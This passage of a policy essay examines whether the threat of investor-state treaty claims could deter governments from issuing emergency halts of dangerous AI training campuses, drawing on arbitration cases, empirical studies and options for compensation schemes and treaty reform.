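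Lavranos (2016), in *After Philip Morris II*, calls regulatory chill a myth. New Zealand did eventually adopt its law, and Philip Morris lost both of its treaty cases. But delaying a law still does harm, and it would do more harm with AI than with tobacco. If a government waited 53 months to restrict a dangerous model, developers would have released several newer generations by then.

### Uber in Colombia

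Uber's dispute with Colombia shows how easily one could mistake a coincidence for evidence that the threat of a claim deterred a government. On 20 December 2019, Colombia's competition authority ordered Uber to stop its ride-hailing service after a complaint from a taxi company. Ten days later, Uber accused the government of arbitrary and discriminatory treatment in its *Notice of Dispute under the United States-Colombia Trade Promotion Agreement* (2019), partly because similar platforms were still running. Uber estimated its damages at more than $250 million, according to Reuters' *Uber ready to take dispute with Colombia to international arbitration*.

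In June 2020 a court in Bogotá overturned the order. The Daily Star's *Colombia court overturns restriction on Uber* reports that the court did so on an ordinary legal ground, that the taxi company had complained too late. Uber had made the same argument in its notice. By then Uber had also been back in Colombia for four months with a new model, in which customers rent a car with a driver. The threat may have influenced officials privately, as the timing could suggest, but the public record doesn't show it.

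### Oil, gas and frozen Russian assets

Tienhaara and colleagues estimate that cancelling the oil and gas projects incompatible with limiting global warming to 1.5°C could expose governments to claims of $340 billion or more. Claims that large could make a finance ministry hesitate, but the estimate is not evidence that any ministry has done so.

Statements by politicians are better evidence. Tienhaara and colleagues report that a former New Zealand climate minister acknowledged concern about claims as one reason the country did not phase out oil and gas faster. Mehranvar cites a Danish climate minister who said that a faster phase-out would have meant "incredibly expensive" compensation. France weakened a 2017 law against oil and gas extraction after the Canadian company Vermilion threatened a claim, but the timing alone does not prove that the threat was the reason.

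The debate over frozen Russian assets is closer to an emergency halt, because it concerns security and European governments had to decide quickly. In 2025 most EU governments wanted to use €90 billion of Russian assets at Euroclear, a financial company in Belgium, to support Ukraine. Belgium blocked the plan. According to PowerShift, a group that campaigns against investment treaties, Belgium's prime minister cited several legal risks, including arbitration under the country's investment treaty with Russia. Four Russian investors had already given Belgium notice of a dispute.

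The same group counts 24 claims that directly challenge sanctions against Russia, 13 of them filed in 2025. These claims have not stopped the EU from adopting new sanctions. So a government may accept the risk of claims for a policy it considers vital and still refuse a further step that seems legally riskier. The Dutch government suspended its Nexperia order five weeks after Wingtech's notice, but China's export ban explains the suspension at least as well as the threat of a claim does.

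### What the larger studies find

Single cases cannot show how common regulatory chill is. The draft paper *Does investor-state dispute settlement lead to regulatory chill?* (Berge and Berger, 2019) compares 855 investor claims against 112 countries between 1990 and 2017 with those countries' later environmental regulation. It finds no overall chill from pending or lost cases. However, pending cases were associated with less new regulation in states with very capable administrations and more in states with weak ones. The published version, *Do investor-state dispute settlement cases influence domestic environmental regulation?* (Berge and Berger, 2021), also finds a stronger negative link between claims and regulation in high-capacity states.

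Most European governments belong to the high-capacity group. Berge and Berger attribute the chill in this group to capable administrations checking draft laws for legal risk, which delays the laws. If they are right, the chill depends on a procedure that a government would probably shorten or skip in an emergency.

Two Canadian interview studies seem to disagree about how this checking works. For *Is It Chilly Out There?*, Côté surveyed and interviewed officials who write health, safety and environmental rules. Only 12% knew of any threatened investment claims, and 42% of those who knew about disputes said this had not influenced their work at all. The rules also grew stricter between 1998 and 2013, although Canada was a frequent target of claims.

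By contrast, Gus Van Harten and Dayna Scott conclude in IISD's *Investment Treaties and the Internal Vetting of Regulatory Proposals* that chill does occur. They interviewed 51 insiders, mostly current or former officials and mainly in Ontario, and found that ministries had changed their procedures to check proposals for treaty risks. A former adviser to the Ontario Cabinet said that the average minister would probably deny any chill, because risky proposals never reach the minister's desk, but that an honest government lawyer would confirm it.

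Both studies could be right, since officials who write rules may never hear why a lawyer objected to a proposal. Van Harten and Scott also found that strong political commitment could override concerns about claims. Several interviewees cited Ontario's 2008 ban on cosmetic pesticides, which went ahead despite the threat of a claim because the public overwhelmingly supported it.

*Global Value Chains as a Constraint on Sovereignty* (Moehlecke, Thrall and Wellhausen, 2023) examines 809 cases filed between 1987 and 2017 and identifies a specific disputed regulation in 371 of them. By 2018, governments had abandoned nearly 24% of those regulations, or about 90, in 20 cases even though they won the arbitration. The study cannot count rules that governments never adopted because they feared a claim.

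A government that wins a case and still gives in is presumably worried about something other than an award. Moehlecke and colleagues think it worries about the investor's place in international supply chains, and they find that trade within those chains falls after a claim. Their evidence that this trade loss makes governments change the rules is mostly descriptive, but the idea fits AI well. If a country's hospitals and banks ran on a US lab's models, the lab could put more pressure on the government by threatening to withdraw them than by filing a treaty claim.

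### Whether paying leads to better decisions

Some economists would keep at least some threat of claims. A government that can close a foreign campus without paying compensation has little reason to consider what the closure costs the owner, who cannot vote. If it has to pay, it will halt the campus only when it thinks the danger justifies the expense. Compensation also makes investors less afraid that a state will change the terms once they have built something they cannot move.

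The economist Kohler finds in a theoretical model that investor arbitration can increase overall welfare for this reason but also distorts regulation. Requiring governments to treat foreign companies the same as domestic ones avoids that distortion, and works better overall if the regulation covers many domestic companies. In most European countries, few domestic labs train the largest models, so equal treatment alone would give a foreign lab little protection.

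A government that pays the full cost of a halt receives only part of the benefit. If a halt removes a one-in-a-thousand risk of a disaster that would cost the world €100 trillion, its expected benefit is €100 billion. If the host country would suffer 1% of the damage, its share of that benefit is only €1 billion. A government that expected to pay €3.4 billion for closing the campus would therefore lose more than it gained, even though the benefit to the world would far exceed the payment.

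This reply seems right for the most serious dangers, because most of the people at risk live in other countries. It is weaker for local dangers, such as a model that disrupts the host country's own payment system. Compensation can also make labs careless, because a lab that expected to be paid for any halt would have less reason to avoid building a system that a government might have to stop.

Investment treaties don't apply the economists' argument consistently. A state owes nothing for a lawful halt, however expensive, but may owe a great deal for an unfair one. Since the standards are vague, a cautious government might avoid even a halt that a tribunal would have upheld. *Regulatory chill and the effect of investor state dispute settlements* (Janeba, 2019) models regulation under this kind of uncertainty.

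### The first order and the renewals

An emergency halt is harder to deter than a packaging law. The company may not know the order is coming, so it has no chance to threaten a claim. Officials have little time to consult trade lawyers. If the danger is obvious, the minister will probably worry more about being blamed for doing nothing than about an award that might come years later.

A European government could also easily afford to compensate the Emirati fund for the first order. If the hypothetical campus earns €500 million a year, as assumed earlier, a 30-day halt costs the fund about €41 million.

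By the time the order comes up for renewal, the fund has hired lawyers and may have given notice of a dispute, and the officials who check legal risks have had time to review the order. If nothing has gone wrong in the meantime, the danger may seem less real, even if the halt is the reason. Each further 90 days adds about €123 million to the possible bill, and making the closure permanent raises it to €3.4 billion.

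Given these numbers, a government could be tempted to renew a temporary order repeatedly without ever making a final decision. Each renewal would be affordable, but together they would leave the developer in the kind of limbo for which Canada had to pay Windstream. A government might also let the campus reopen too early. The threat of claims is therefore probably most likely to deter halts where the danger is serious but slow to prove.

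### Designing a cheaper halt

A government can reduce its liability without changing any treaty. The simplest way is to give the order an expiry date and require a new decision, with new evidence, for each renewal. A tribunal can then separate the justified period from the rest. The government can also reduce its liability by narrowing the order. If the campus could earn 60% of its usual income by running other customers' models, each 90-day period would cost the fund €49 million instead of €123 million.

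The authority should record its evidence and the milder measures it rejected on the first day of a halt. Within days, the lab and the campus owner should get a hearing with someone who can lift the order. Foreign and domestic labs should face the same tests and threshold. An order that applies to any model with a certain dangerous capability is easier to defend than one that names a company.

Governments could also have their treaty lawyers review the emergency procedure in advance. Otherwise, the review might delay an urgent halt, or the authority might skip it and make avoidable mistakes.

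**Agreed compensation** is a more ambitious option. A permit or contract for a new campus could require the state to cover wages, loan interest and other fixed costs during a safety halt, but not lost profits. In return, the investor would waive further claims over a halt that followed the agreed procedure. The state would then know how much each extra month of the halt would cost. The investor would get a smaller sum, but within weeks instead of years. To avoid rewarding carelessness, the state could exclude a developer whose own negligence made the halt necessary.

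Such a scheme has legal risks. A tribunal might refuse to apply a waiver to conduct that nobody foresaw, such as a halt ordered in bad faith. In the EU, the Commission might also examine whether generous payments were unlawful state aid. The government could still offer compensation after a halt, as Germany did when it settled with nuclear companies, but by then the investor would have more bargaining power.

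### Changing the treaties

Two states can issue a joint interpretation of their treaty, stating for instance that a good-faith safety halt of an AI system is not an expropriation. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, tribunals must take such agreements into account, and some newer treaties make them binding. The European Union's *Decision (EU) 2025/1904* (2025) concerns one such agreement, on Energy Charter Treaty claims within the EU. The states should act before a dispute arises, since Canada's support for Colombia's interpretation during the *Eco Oro* case came too late to persuade the tribunal's majority.

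A stronger option is to exclude AI safety measures from investor arbitration, as some countries have done for tobacco. *The Chilling Effect* (Rimmer, 2017) describes the tobacco exclusion in the Trans-Pacific Partnership. This kind of exclusion prevents the claim itself, so it works better than a general safety exception like the one in *Eco Oro*.

Deciding what counts as an AI safety measure is difficult. Cigarettes are easy to identify, but a government could describe almost any restriction on a foreign lab as a safety rule. Tienhaara and colleagues see the same problem in climate policy, where excluding fossil fuels from a treaty is straightforward but excluding "climate policy" would require a procedure to decide what qualifies. For AI, the two states could exclude halts of training runs above a fixed size, or let their safety institutes decide jointly whether a measure is genuinely about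 safety. A size limit would be clearer, but it would not cover a halt to training a small model with a dangerous capability.

A state can also end the treaty. If it does so alone, the sunset clause continues to protect existing investments. For example, if a government ended its treaty with the UAE in 2027 and the treaty had a 20-year sunset clause, the fund's existing campus would keep its protection until 2047, beyond the end of its expected working life. Termination would help only with campuses built later.

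If both states agree to end the treaty, they can cancel the sunset clause too, as most EU members did with the treaties among themselves in 2020. Mehranvar also recommends a declaration that the clause does not cover measures taken after termination, because tribunals might otherwise extend it to them. A government may have to offer something in return for the other state's consent. The UAE, for example, would be giving up protection for its own funds.

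| Change | Who must agree | Effect on a campus that already exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint interpretation | Both states | Narrows its protection if the tribunal accepts the interpretation |
| Exclusion of AI safety measures | Both states | Can block claims over future halts if the text says so |
| Termination by one state | The host state alone | None until the sunset clause runs out |
| Agreed termination | Both states | Ends its protection if the states also cancel the sunset clause |

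Governments sometimes hesitate to end treaties because they fear losing investment, but Tienhaara and colleagues say decades of research have failed to show that investor arbitration affects investment flows. Investors can also buy political risk insurance from providers such as the World Bank's guarantee agency, which, according to Mehranvar, issued more than $8 billion in new guarantees in its 2024 financial year. But insurers may exclude safety halts or charge a lot to cover them.

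### Blocking awards, as the EU does for sanctions

In July 2025 the EU tried a more drastic method with its 18th package of sanctions against Russia. The rules bar certain Russian and Belarusian investors from pursuing treaty claims over the sanctions (Hanna 2025, *Targeting Russia and Belarus Through Investment Arbitration*). Member states must refuse to enforce any resulting award and must raise every available objection to it. They can also sue the investor, and those who control it, to recover their losses and legal costs. Member states may still defend themselves before the tribunal (Noerr, *The EU's 18th Sanctions Package and its ban on ISDS*).

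The EU could pass a similar law for AI halts, but it would only partly work. EU law cannot stop a tribunal in London or Hong Kong from hearing a case. PowerShift notes that all three tribunals already in place in sanctions cases against EU members had their seat outside the EU. An investor who won could look for the state's assets in the United States or Britain, whose courts have already ruled against Spain. Switzerland has adopted rules like the EU's, which leaves investors with one fewer alternative, but it did so to support sanctions and might not do the same for an AI law.

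The legal justification would also be weaker. Refusing to honour an award normally breaches the investment treaty and, for ICSID awards, the ICSID Convention as well. The EU defends its sanctions rules as countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may take in response to another state's breach of international law. Hanna doubts that this argument works against private investors even in Russia's case. It would hardly apply to an Emirati fund, because the UAE would have done nothing wrong. A law that blocked such awards would also give other countries a reason to ignore awards won by European investors.

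### An international agreement to halt AI

If many countries agreed to halt dangerous AI development, their agreement would not automatically override older investment treaties. Under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention, when the same states are parties to two treaties on the same subject, the later one prevails where the two are incompatible. A tribunal could easily find the two compatible, because the host state can close the campus, as the new agreement would require, and also compensate the owner, as the investment treaty might require. The new agreement would therefore need an explicit clause barring investors from bringing claims over halts that it requires.

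Even that would bind only the states that joined. If France and the UAE were both parties, they could give up the fund's right to claim. If the UAE stayed out, France would still owe it everything their investment treaty promises. The agreement could still help France's defence, because it would be good evidence that the halt had a genuine purpose and was not aimed at one investor. Uruguay benefited similarly from the international convention on tobacco control.

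A binding decision of the UN Security Council would be more powerful. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, members' obligations under the Charter prevail over their obligations under other treaties, and the Council could add an explicit ban on claims. But the United States and China, which are home to most of the leading labs, both have a veto, so each would have to support the decision or at least abstain.

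An agreement could also require its members to pay into a common fund for the owners of closed campuses, so that the host state would no longer bear the whole cost of protecting everyone else. In the earlier example, a state that would suffer 1% of the damage would pay 1% of the €3.4 billion, or €34 million, for a halt worth €1 billion to it.
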